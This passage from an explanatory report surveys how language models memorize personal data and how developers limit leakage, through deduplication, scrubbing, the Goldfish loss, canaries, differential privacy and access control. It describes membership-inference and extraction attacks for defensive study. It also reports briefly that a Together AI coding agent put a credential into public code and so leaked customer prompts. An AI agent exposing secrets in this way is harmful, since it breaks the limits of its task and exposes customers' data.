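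Lee and colleagues use sequences of five words and 9,000 hash values, in 450 groups of 20. Two documents are a possible match if all the values in at least one group agree. For a similarity of s, the chance of this is:

P(possible match) = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that two documents are flagged as a possible match is 99.5% at a similarity of 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and 1.6% at 0.6. A slower comparison then checks each possible match. The method works well for long web pages that differ only in a date or a place name, but not for short notes. The two tickets above each contain only one five-word sequence, and those sequences differ, so their similarity by this measure is zero.

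### How much copying deduplication prevents

C4's curators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but Lee and colleagues found a 61-word passage about wedding designs that still occurred 61,036 times. They trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4 and two on deduplicated versions, then generated 100,000 samples from each without a prompt. The table shows the share of output tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from C4.

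| Training data | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-copies removed with MinHash | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication cut copying by a factor of 6 to 14, and the models predicted new text as well as before.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tested two of the same models in another way. In a million samples, the model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data. The model trained without exact repeats produced 68,090, or 21 times fewer. Because the models are the same, this isn't independent confirmation. They also found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one, which explains why removing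 extra copies reduces extraction so much.

Some copying remained after deduplication, and an attacker could still recognize it. On the copied passages, a membership test that used a reference model scored 0.87, compared with 0.88 before deduplication (guessing scores 0.5). Newer work also assumes that models memorize despite deduplication. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses 20,000 memorized passages for each of two Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile.

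Deduplication leaves a record that occurs once in place and keeps one copy of any record that repeats. Lee and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient to remove bank passwords or medical records. Training for more epochs also adds to the risk. In Kandpal and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often the model reproduced passages from its training data, regardless of how many copies the data contained.

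### Passages that differ by a few words

The amount of repetition found in a dataset depends on the search method. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a check of web text using document fingerprints, which flagged about 0.7% of the documents as near-copies. The fingerprints gave false matches for long documents, so a search for shared passages replaced them there and found that 21.67% of the data, measured in bytes, was duplicated. The two figures cover different documents and use different units, but a low share of near-copied documents doesn't mean that a collection has little repeated text.

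Searching for shared passages can miss near-copies, as Shilov and colleagues showed with SlimPajama. Its builders had already removed near-identical documents, which cut the original collection by 49.6%. The researchers took 100-token passages with 1,000 exact copies each and simulated the removal of 50-token repeats. For each passage, about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits survived. If each near-copy has at least 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy, as their experiments suggest, the survivors have the combined effect of at least 750 exact copies. The simulation probably overstates the problem somewhat, because it removed only near-copies that shared 50 tokens with the passage under study, while a real run would also remove text that matched other documents.

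Another test used copies of a passage with one random token inserted after every 20 tokens. A search for exact 50-token repeats finds none of these copies, but each still contributed 0.83 times as much to memorization as an exact copy.

Exact copies are worth removing even when near-copies remain. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), adding a ninth identical copy of a passage left a clear trace in GPT-2. Each copy adds to memorization, so removing even one should reduce it.

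*AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), the university's own account of the SlimPajama research, applies the research to office work. One employee asks a chatbot to improve an email about a confidential project, another asks it to rewrite slides, and a third wants talking points. Deduplication would keep all three prompts. The example is plausible for a project name or sales figure in all three, but the experiments give less reason to worry about the general content, because shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Varga's five tickets are similar, because the callback number they share is too short for either method to catch.

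### Scrubbing names and numbers

Pattern matching finds strings with a fixed shape. A rule for three digits, a hyphen and four digits finds 555-0147 but not "555 0147" or "triple five, oh one four seven", and it also removes any part number with the same shape. Names have no fixed shape, so scrubbers find them with a tagger, a model trained on labelled text to recognize names, places and organizations. A tagger uses the surrounding words, so it can recognize "Varga" after "Customer" even if it has never seen the name, but it may miss the name in "varga rang again re router".

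The scrubber then replaces what it found. *LLM-PBE* (2024) describes replacing every name with the same tag, such as "[NAME]", or with a random alternative, such as "John" for "Mike". With tags, any name left in the text is a real one that the scrubber missed. Random names make such misses less harmful, because an attacker who extracts a name from the model can't easily tell whether it is real. Always using the same substitute for the same person is riskier, because it keeps that person's records linked, and the combined records may reveal who the person is.

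A scrubber's recall is the share of the real items that it finds. For a dataset with 10 million phone numbers and a recall of 95%:

missed numbers = 10,000,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 500,000

If each of the company's 200,000 tickets contains one number, a scrubber that catches 95% of them would miss 10,000. Frequent callers are at greater risk because their numbers appear in more tickets. If Varga's number is in five tickets and the scrubber's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In practice the mistakes are probably related, because a rule that fails on one agent's way of writing numbers will fail on all of that agent's tickets.

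Scrubbing can also make a model more likely to memorize the copies it misses. As the experiments with bank customers' codes showed, a model is more likely to memorize a number in an agent's reply if the scrubber has removed it from the customer's message.

The company has an advantage over someone who cleans web pages, because its customer database lists the names and numbers to look for. A program could search each ticket for the customer's details, ignoring spaces, punctuation and capitals. It would still miss misspellings and the number of a neighbour who let the engineer in.

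### What remains after scrubbing

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of scrubbing on fine-tuned models in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. They used two taggers to replace 21 categories of personal data with a blank. They cite earlier results on medical text, in which a tagger found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers. The table compares two versions of GPT-2 Large that they fine-tuned on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

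| Measure | Original text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data recovered by sampling | 23% | 0% |
| Correct answer chosen from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% |
| Membership inference score (guessing scores 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | 9 | 16 |

Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to scrub the training text and to recognize personal data in the output, so the 0% doesn't show that scrubbing stopped every leak. A name that the taggers missed in both places would stay in the training set, and the test wouldn't count it if the model produced it. The researchers acknowledge this and conclude that scrubbing can't fully prevent leakage.

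Membership inference doesn't have this limitation, and it still worked well on the scrubbed model. A court case is still distinctive without its names, and so is a support ticket about a router that fails whenever the customer's neighbour uses a welding machine.

Scrubbing also made the model less accurate, raising its perplexity from 9 to 16. That is a large rise, because perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between. But perplexity rose to 14 when the researchers merely blanked out personal data in the unprotected model's output, so most of the rise probably came from names and dates the model could no longer predict. A help assistant doesn't need to predict customers' names, so the company might lose less than these figures suggest.

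### Revoking a key

Scanners can find many credentials more easily than names, because services often give their keys a fixed prefix and length. But deleting a key from a dataset protects less than revoking it, because the service still accepts the key from anyone who downloaded an earlier copy or extracted it from a model.

The owner should therefore revoke the key first and clean the dataset afterwards. Revocation can't undo earlier access, so the owner also has to check the service's logs for unauthorized logins. Someone has to find the key before anyone can revoke it, but keys that expire automatically reduce this problem. If a 30-day key enters a training set in January, it no longer works when the model comes out in June, even if every scan missed it.

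### What the Apertus developers did

*Apertus* gives an unusually full account of how a developer cleaned 15 trillion tokens of training data. The developers checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the largest websites in their data. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they removed its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. They kept pages from sites with no available robots.txt file.

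Their scrubbing was much narrower. They used pattern matching to replace email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers, and they didn't scrub mathematics or code because the patterns matched too many harmless strings there. If Varga's ticket had been on a web page in their data, the scrubbing would have left in her name and phone number.

The developers also changed the training loss, using a method called the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation:

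loss = −(1/|G|) × sum over all tokens of Gᵢ × log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that count toward the loss. Apertus skips about one token in 50. A hash of the preceding 50 tokens determines which ones, so the model skips the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage and doesn't learn them from any of the copies. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each skipped token without having learned it there, and a wrong prediction can make the rest of the output diverge from the original.

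Neither Apertus model reproduced the book passages that the developers had planted, but this doesn't prove that the Goldfish loss was responsible, because a very large training set also dilutes repeated text. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* compares models trained with and without this loss. After 128 exposures, a standard model with 8 billion parameters reproduced most test passages almost perfectly, scoring above 0.95 on a measure of overlap with the original. Models trained with the Goldfish loss scored below 0.4 and did about as well as the standard model on ordinary tasks. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that a stronger version of the loss, which skips half the tokens, reduced exact copying by models with 70 and 405 billion parameters to about the level for text they hadn't trained on.

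The drawback is that the model learns from fewer tokens. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), a model that skipped one token in four performed worse than a standard model after the same amount of text, but matched it once it had learned from as many tokens. That takes a third more text, compared with 2% more at Apertus's setting.

These tests used long passages, and the Goldfish loss protects short secrets much less. If each of the last four digits of Varga's number has a 2% chance of being skipped, the model has a 92% chance (0.98⁴) of learning all four. If it skips one, an attacker has only ten possibilities to try. Differently worded tickets weaken the protection further, because the hash depends on the preceding words. It therefore picks different tokens to skip in each ticket, and the model can learn from one ticket the digit it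 skipped in another.

### Planting test strings before release

The book passages in Apertus served as canaries, test strings that developers plant in training data to check later whether the model memorized them. The developers stopped planting them after 12 trillion tokens, so the test doesn't show what the models retain from the last fifth of training, when records are often at greater risk.

A good test also needs strings that stay out of the training set for comparison. Shilov and colleagues flip a coin to decide whether to plant each canary, then check whether the model's probabilities distinguish the planted ones from the rest. Wei and colleagues also plant one of two paraphrases of a sentence and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Comparing probabilities can reveal traces of a string that the model would not reproduce.

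The broadband company could write 300 fake tickets with invented customers and add them to the export before cleaning it, so that these canaries test the scrubber as well as the training. Each invented customer should have as many tickets as a real one, each worded differently. If the company plants identical copies instead, deduplication will remove all but one of each, and the test will understate the risk to customers like Varga.

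Suppose the company then trains a trial model and can't extract any of the 300 numbers. The true leak rate could still be as high as 1% (the 95% confidence limit), which would mean 2,000 of the 200,000 real tickets. This estimate assumes that the fake tickets are as easy to memorize as real ones. If the company extracts any of the numbers, it can improve the cleaning and retrain before any customer uses the assistant.

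### Training on synthetic tickets

The company could train the assistant on synthetic tickets instead of real ones. Whether this removes the problem depends on whether the synthetic tickets are derived from real ones. If an engineer writes templates and fills them with invented details, nothing from Varga's ticket enters the training data, but the assistant won't learn how real customers describe their faults.

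Asking a chat model to rewrite each real ticket keeps more of that variety, but also some of the original text. When Shilov and colleagues had chat models paraphrase 100-token passages, each paraphrase contributed on average between 0.13 and 0.34 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. The highest figure was for GPT-4o, whose paraphrases kept the most wording. A phone number is more exposed than these averages suggest, because a faithful rewrite would normally keep it unchanged. The company would have to scrub the tickets before rewriting them, and that scrubbing would have the same limits on recall.

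A third option is to fine-tune a generator on the real tickets and sample new ones from it. This generator can memorize Varga's number just as the assistant did. If one in every 10,000 samples copies a real ticket, a synthetic set of 200,000 tickets will contain about 20 copies. If tickets behave like the passages in Kandpal and colleagues' tests, a ticket that appears 10 times as often as another in the real data will appear 1,000 times as often in the synthetic data. Deduplicating the real tickets first would reduce this effect, and training the generator with differential privacy would limit how much it could reveal about any one ticket.

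The company can search the finished synthetic set for real customers' names together with their numbers. A search for numbers alone would flag about 4,000 of the 200,000 tickets even if the generator had invented every number at random.

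## Training with differential privacy

If the scrubber misses Ilse Varga's phone number, the company can still limit how much the model learns from her ticket by training with differential privacy. This differs from data cleaning because her number stays in the training set, where any engineer who opens the file can read it. It also differs from access control because the limit is the same for every user, including someone with a copy of the weights.

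### Epsilon and delta

Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one of them contains Varga's ticket. Training involves random choices, so either set could lead to many different models. In the definition that Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every group S of possible results:

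Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This must hold in both directions and for any ticket, not just hers. Epsilon (ε) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. At ε = 0 they are almost equal, so the model reveals next to nothing about whether the ticket was in the training data. At ε = 2, one can be up to e² (about 7.39) times the other. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that exceed this limit. I leave it out of the calculations below unless stated otherwise.

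S can be any group of results, including all the models that would lead an attacker to the right phone number. A random guess at the last four digits has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If Varga's number is only in that one ticket and ε is 2, an attacker's best guess has at most a 7.4 in 10,000 chance, however many queries they make first.

The same limit applies to an attacker who wants to know whether her ticket was in the training set:

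odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

An attacker who starts with a 1% belief has odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. Multiplying those odds by 7.39 gives odds of 0.0746, or a probability of 0.0746/1.0746, about 7%.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 96.8% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. But at ε = 8, the mathematical guarantee alone rules out very little. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) calls the worst-case implications of such a value "dubious".

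### DP-SGD step by step

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each training step, the program does the following:

1. It draws a random batch, giving every ticket the same small chance of selection.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each ticket in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. It clips each gradient. If a gradient g is longer than a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C: clip(g) = g × min(1, C/‖g‖).
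4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every coordinate, and divides by the batch size.
5. It updates the weights with this noisy average.
6. A privacy accountant, which is another piece of software, adds the step's cost to a running total. Training has to stop when the total reaches the chosen ε.

Suppose Varga's ticket has the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5. With C = 1, clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). With σ = 1, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, which is enough to hide her ticket's contribution. But if 400 of the 500 tickets in the batch each push the same weight by 0.5 in the same direction, their total is 200, which the noise barely changes. The model can therefore learn how customers usually describe a broken router but learns very little from any one ticket.

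Calculating a separate gradient for each example takes more computation, and the noise makes the model less accurate. To limit the loss of accuracy, developers can use larger batches, which spread the noise over more examples, or LoRA, which leaves far fewer coordinates that need noise.

### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. Sinha and McKenna (2025) announced it in *VaultGemma* as the most capable model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report, also called *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

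The developers used the same 13 trillion tokens as for Gemma 2, an earlier Google model. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences, so training used each sequence about four times on average. The ε of 2 covers all these repetitions.

The developers ran the usual 50-token test of discoverable extraction on about a million training passages. They found no exact copies and no near copies within a 10% edit distance, whereas every non-private Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some passages.

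The loss of quality was large:

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The developers compare VaultGemma to non-private models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap between it and VaultGemma.

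Differential privacy makes rare facts especially hard to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some of them about AI products that appeared after GPT-J's original training data ended. They then had the model write articles about those products and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. The share was 32.9% before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with differential privacy at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. At ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing useful about them. Software scored the claims and sometimes disagreed with people, but human reviewers also found more unsupported claims with differential privacy.

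A fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. Feldman's argument about rare examples predicts this kind of loss. If only one ticket describes the fix for an unusual router fault, DP-SGD makes both the fix and the phone number beside it harder for the assistant to learn.

### Private training in products

Google uses differential privacy to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a new version of the system, in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it to secure server hardware. The hardware decrypts the data only for programs that Google has listed in a public log, so outsiders can check what those programs do. These measures control access to the uploaded data, and differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals about any one phone.

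In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast with the new English model as with the old one. The new model's privacy loss, measured in zCDP, was 0.215, a third of the old model's 0.641. With δ at one in ten billion, the standard conversion gives an ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. The system had trained models of at most 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

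Private fine-tuning is possible for larger models. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on internal code at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Based on another model's ratings, private fine-tuning kept about 70% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. A membership inference test scored 0.606 on the private model and 0.901 on the ordinary one (guessing scores 0.5). But the private model trained on 80,000 examples, because its training stopped at the privacy limit, while the ordinary model trained on 8 million. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the protection came from DP-SGD. The limit was also very loose, since at ε = 30 the probabilities may differ by a factor of ten trillion. JetBrains used the model only for research.

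### One phone number in ten sequences

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers a single training sequence, but the same text can appear in several. Its developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy is a separate unit under the guarantee. They also packed documents into fixed-length sequences, which could split one document across sequences or combine several in one.

Suppose Varga's number appears in k sequences. Removing one of them changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Removing the next can change it by another factor of e^ε, and so on, which makes e^(kε) in total. The effective ε is therefore k times as large. For ε = 2:

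| Sequences with her number | Effective ε | Highest belief that they were used, starting from 1% | Highest chance of guessing four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 4 | 35.5% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.6% | No useful limit |
| 10 | 20 | Over 99.9999% | No useful limit |

Delta also grows: with ten sequences, VaultGemma's δ rises from about one in ten billion to 0.8%. Chua and colleagues point out that tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD, so the true limits may be somewhat better. When a limit is weak, the guarantee no longer rules out a leak of the number, though the number won't necessarily leak.

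Repeated text is easier to extract from VaultGemma. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi gave the model the beginnings of 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile. It completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of similar size and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which is twice as large. Google hasn't published VaultGemma's training set, so the number of copies it contained is unknown, and the researchers ran no control on text the model had never seen. The result is still consistent with the guarantee and with Google's test, for which Google sampled the training data evenly and so drew mostly text with few copies.

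The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how engineers prepare the data. Deduplication lowers k, and packing can too, since about twenty of the company's 50-token tickets fit into one sequence. If an engineer puts each customer's tickets in a separate sequence, Varga's five tickets count as one unit.

### Protecting a person instead of a sequence

A more direct solution is to make the person the protected unit. The two training sets being compared then differ by all of one customer's data, whether that is one ticket or fifty. In Chua and colleagues' version of the Enron email dataset, the median sender had 2 records, but one had 5,049. By the simple formula, a per-record guarantee of ε = 2 gives that sender an ε of more than 10,000.

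One way to protect each person is to keep at most k of their records and add enough noise to cover all k. Chua and colleagues found that the best cap for this method depended on ε. A low cap discards useful text, while a high one requires more noise. At ε = 1, five records per sender gave better predictions than two or ten, but at ε = 8, ten was best.

The other way is to change DP-SGD so that it draws customers instead of tickets. For each customer drawn, the program averages the gradients of several tickets and clips that average. Varga's five tickets together can then have no more influence on a step than another customer's single ticket.

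Both methods need a reliable customer identifier on every ticket. If Varga has two accounts, the program treats her as two people and her ε doubles. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, lists limiting each user's contribution as a preprocessing step. It also warns that many algorithms, in their standard form, protect only single examples, so an engineer has to check which unit a reported ε refers to.

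A record may also concern several people. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email to Bob in which the sender hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If the company counts this email only towards the sender's limit, Bob has no protection against other people's emails about him. The researchers instead assign each email to its sender and all its recipients, then choose a set in which nobody has more than k emails. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, so they use a faster method that favours emails with few participants.

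This works only for people whom the records identify. An email's header lists its recipients, but a ticket may mention the neighbour who let the engineer in and have no field for that neighbour's name. If tickets from several customers contain the neighbour's phone number, the guarantee for each customer doesn't fully protect it.

### The dispute over public pretraining

Private training from scratch reduces quality so much that most developers start from a model that someone else trained on web data without differential privacy, and apply DP-SGD only when they fine-tune it on their own records. Pretraining can greatly improve accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the best private model without pretraining classified 39.4% of images correctly at ε = 8. A private model pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at the much stricter ε = 1.

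Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini report these figures in *Position*, their 2022 critique of public pretraining, but they object to calling the resulting models private. They give the example of Peter W., whose phone number GPT-2 learned from a web page. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on its users' messages with an ε of 0.1 and the model then completed Peter's number, the company could correctly reply that its guarantee covers only the messages. Tramèr and his colleagues doubt that this would satisfy him, and fear that such cases will erode trust in differential privacy where it covers all the data, as in a census.

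They also argue that researchers often test the method on "private" data that closely resembles the public data, so the results may not carry over to medical records or other text that is rare on the web. They add that the best pretrained models are too large to run on a phone, so users have to send their own data to a company's server.

The strongest reply to the first objection is that public pretraining doesn't weaken the guarantee for the fine-tuning data. If the broadband company fine-tunes with differential privacy, the limit on what the model reveals about its customers' tickets holds whatever the base model has memorized. The authors accept this but object to calling the model "private". The company could meet that objection by stating that the guarantee covers its customers' tickets but not the base model's training data. The authors anticipate a similar reply, that the public only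 needs better information, and answer that people already struggle to understand differential privacy without having to distinguish two classes of data. Their answer is a good reason not to advertise the model simply as "private", but it doesn't justify fine-tuning without differential privacy.

Some researchers have tried to make the pretraining itself less objectionable:

- VaultGemma applies differential privacy from the start, at the cost in quality described above. Its developers agree that private fine-tuning alone can create a false sense of security.
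- *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) combines private pretraining with a small amount of public data.
- *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) selects pretraining text from the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed works. At ε = 1, choosing the mixture to suit the private task lowered perplexity on mathematical text by about 13% compared with an even mixture. But a licence settles copyright and doesn't show that a page contains no personal data.

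There is also some evidence against the second objection. A later version of the critique cites work in which models pretrained on public images came close to non-private accuracy on chest X-rays after private fine-tuning. That work didn't include private training from scratch, so it is unclear how much the pretraining helped.

### Theoretical limits and measured attacks

A theoretical ε is an upper limit on leakage, while an attack gives a lower one. If a membership test correctly flags a share TPR of the training records and wrongly flags a share FPR of the others, the true ε must be at least:

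ε_measured = log((TPR − δ) / FPR)

*SnapAudit* (2025) gives this formula, using cautious estimates of both rates to allow for chance. A test that finds 10% of the training records with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% implies an ε of at least log(100), or about 4.6. If the developer had reported an ε of 2, the developer's privacy calculation or software would have to be wrong.

Measured values of ε are often far below the theoretical ones. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports an audit of image models with a theoretical ε of 8. Using random test images, the audit measured an ε of only 0.15 after training from scratch and 0.48 after fine-tuning. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* reports that audits with a stronger attacker can get within about 30% of the theoretical limit, for example when the attacker controls the gradients of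 a planted record. Someone who can only chat with the model has no such control, but the developer can't assume that every attacker will be so limited.

The choice of test matters just as much for language models. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares two membership tests on Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on several datasets. One test used the base model as its reference, and the other used an extra model fine-tuned on similar data. The table gives average scores.

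| Fine-tuning data | Reference model | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the pretraining data | Base model | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Unlike the pretraining data | Fine-tuned model | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Like the pretraining data | Base model | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Like the pretraining data | Fine-tuned model | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

At ε = 8, the weaker test would suggest almost complete protection, but the stronger one still detects a clear difference.

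The scores of 0.61 and 0.64 at ε = 0.1 are suspiciously high, because differential privacy limits the expected score to e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε)), or about 0.55, when the training records are chosen at random. Something other than leakage from the private model must have raised the scores. The two groups of records may have differed in some other way, or the extra reference model may have trained on records from the comparison group.

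Marek and colleagues conclude that leakage is greater when the fine-tuning data resembles the pretraining data. Their averages at ε = 8 support this only weakly, and the direction of the effect depends on the fine-tuning method. Scores on the stronger test were higher for similar data when the researchers trained only an added prefix (0.90 against 0.63), but lower when they trained only the last layer (0.70 against 0.87).

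*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) says low measured leakage is necessary for privacy but often not sufficient, and recommends using DP-SGD as well. The broadband company would therefore choose an ε per customer before training, then try to extract fake customers' numbers from the finished model. If the attacks succeed more often than the theory allows, the most likely causes are a bug in the training code or a customer whose tickets have more than one identifier.

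## What access control can and cannot protect

Differential privacy limits what the finished assistant reveals about Ilse Varga, but it doesn't protect the file that contains her exported ticket. The company has to restrict access to that file and to the record of every conversation its assistant has. Several AI companies have exposed files like these, usually through mistakes that ordinary access control is meant to prevent.

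### Exposed files and chat logs

302.ai is an intermediary that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that the company had left 17.6 million files (22.72 terabytes) in online storage that anyone could open. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), the files included more than 144,000 chat logs with users' prompts and the assistants' replies. Some logs contained home addresses and dates of birth, which users had probably typed themselves. Other logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, which did much the same job as the broadband company's assistant. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied the files, which went offline after its researchers contacted 302.ai.

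Microsoft had made a similar mistake with even more data. In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft researchers trying to share image-recognition models had published a link to their entire storage account. The account held 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages. The link also let visitors change and delete files, so an intruder could have tampered with the models. A read-only link to the models' folder would have prevented both the exposure of private data and the risk of tampering.

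In both cases, visitors could read the records exactly as the companies had stored them, without querying a model, so training with differential privacy would have made no difference. Scrubbing would have helped because it changes the file itself, but correct permissions protect the whole file and take less work.

A login page establishes who someone is, but a separate check has to decide what that person may read. The OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) describes a web portal run by the toy company Bondu, where anyone with a Gmail account could read children's conversations with their toys. The app Chat & Ask AI had a similar weakness in its storage service that let outsiders easily register as authenticated users. 404 Media reports that a security researcher used it to access 300 million messages from more than 25 million people.

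### Fake keys in two million prompts

A company has less control over its prompts once it sends them to another company's model. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested what happens to such prompts. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, such as an Amazon cloud key to an empty account. If anyone used a link or credential, the team could tell which prompt it came from.

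*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that attackers had broken into three companies that run models for others. None knew until Dragos told them, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the keys in them within hours.

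Dragos didn't name the three companies, but Together AI has disclosed how its customers' prompts leaked. It had collected prompt samples for software testing and stored them in a private repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then put a credential for that repository into public code. An outsider used the credential to download the samples, which included five fake credentials that security researchers had planted. The outsider also tested secrets found in the prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. The owners of any real secrets in those prompts have to revoke them, as with the keys that Ayrey found in public datasets.

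Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for access to models, each request goes to the reseller with the lowest price, and a reseller who turns on request logging can read and keep the requests. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the resellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. A request may pass through several companies on its way to a model, and each can read both the prompt and the reply in full.

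Many services offer zero data retention, which means they don't routinely store prompts or replies after processing them. Attackers also stole some requests sent under this policy. An intruder on the server can copy a prompt while the model is answering it, so, as Moore wrote, "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a case in which someone who had taken over one of its servers could have watched users' requests, including those in a confidential mode.

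After the Dragos report, OpenRouter, which passes customers' AI requests to many companies, removed three of those companies. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points for particular models. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), some of these actions were precautions, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter hadn't named the three companies by December 1, so they may not be the three that Dragos found.

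The fake keys are better evidence of theft than the links. Someone who tries a key from another person's prompt is almost certainly misusing it, but software may open a link automatically. One Chinese lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, later explained that its security monitoring had been extracting links from some requests and opening some of them, even when customers had asked for zero retention. The company found no sign that prompts or replies had reached outsiders. The experiment can't detect a thief who copies prompts but never uses the keys or links, so the true number of breaches may be higher.

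None of this is evidence of memorization. Dragos detected people and programs that had read the prompts, which they could do without extracting anything from a model's weights. When an attacker tries a key within hours, there has hardly been time to train a model on the prompt, release it and extract the key. To test for memorization, the team would have to prompt later models for the fake keys and compare the results with those for similar keys it had never sent to anyone. Most of the fake keys would be poor candidates for memorization because each was unique.

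### Controls at the chat window

Even if the company secures all its files and runs the assistant on its own servers, a stranger can still type Varga's name into the chat window. The company can put controls between the stranger and the model, but none of them changes the weights. If the model had an 81% chance of completing her number before the controls were added, it has the same chance afterwards.

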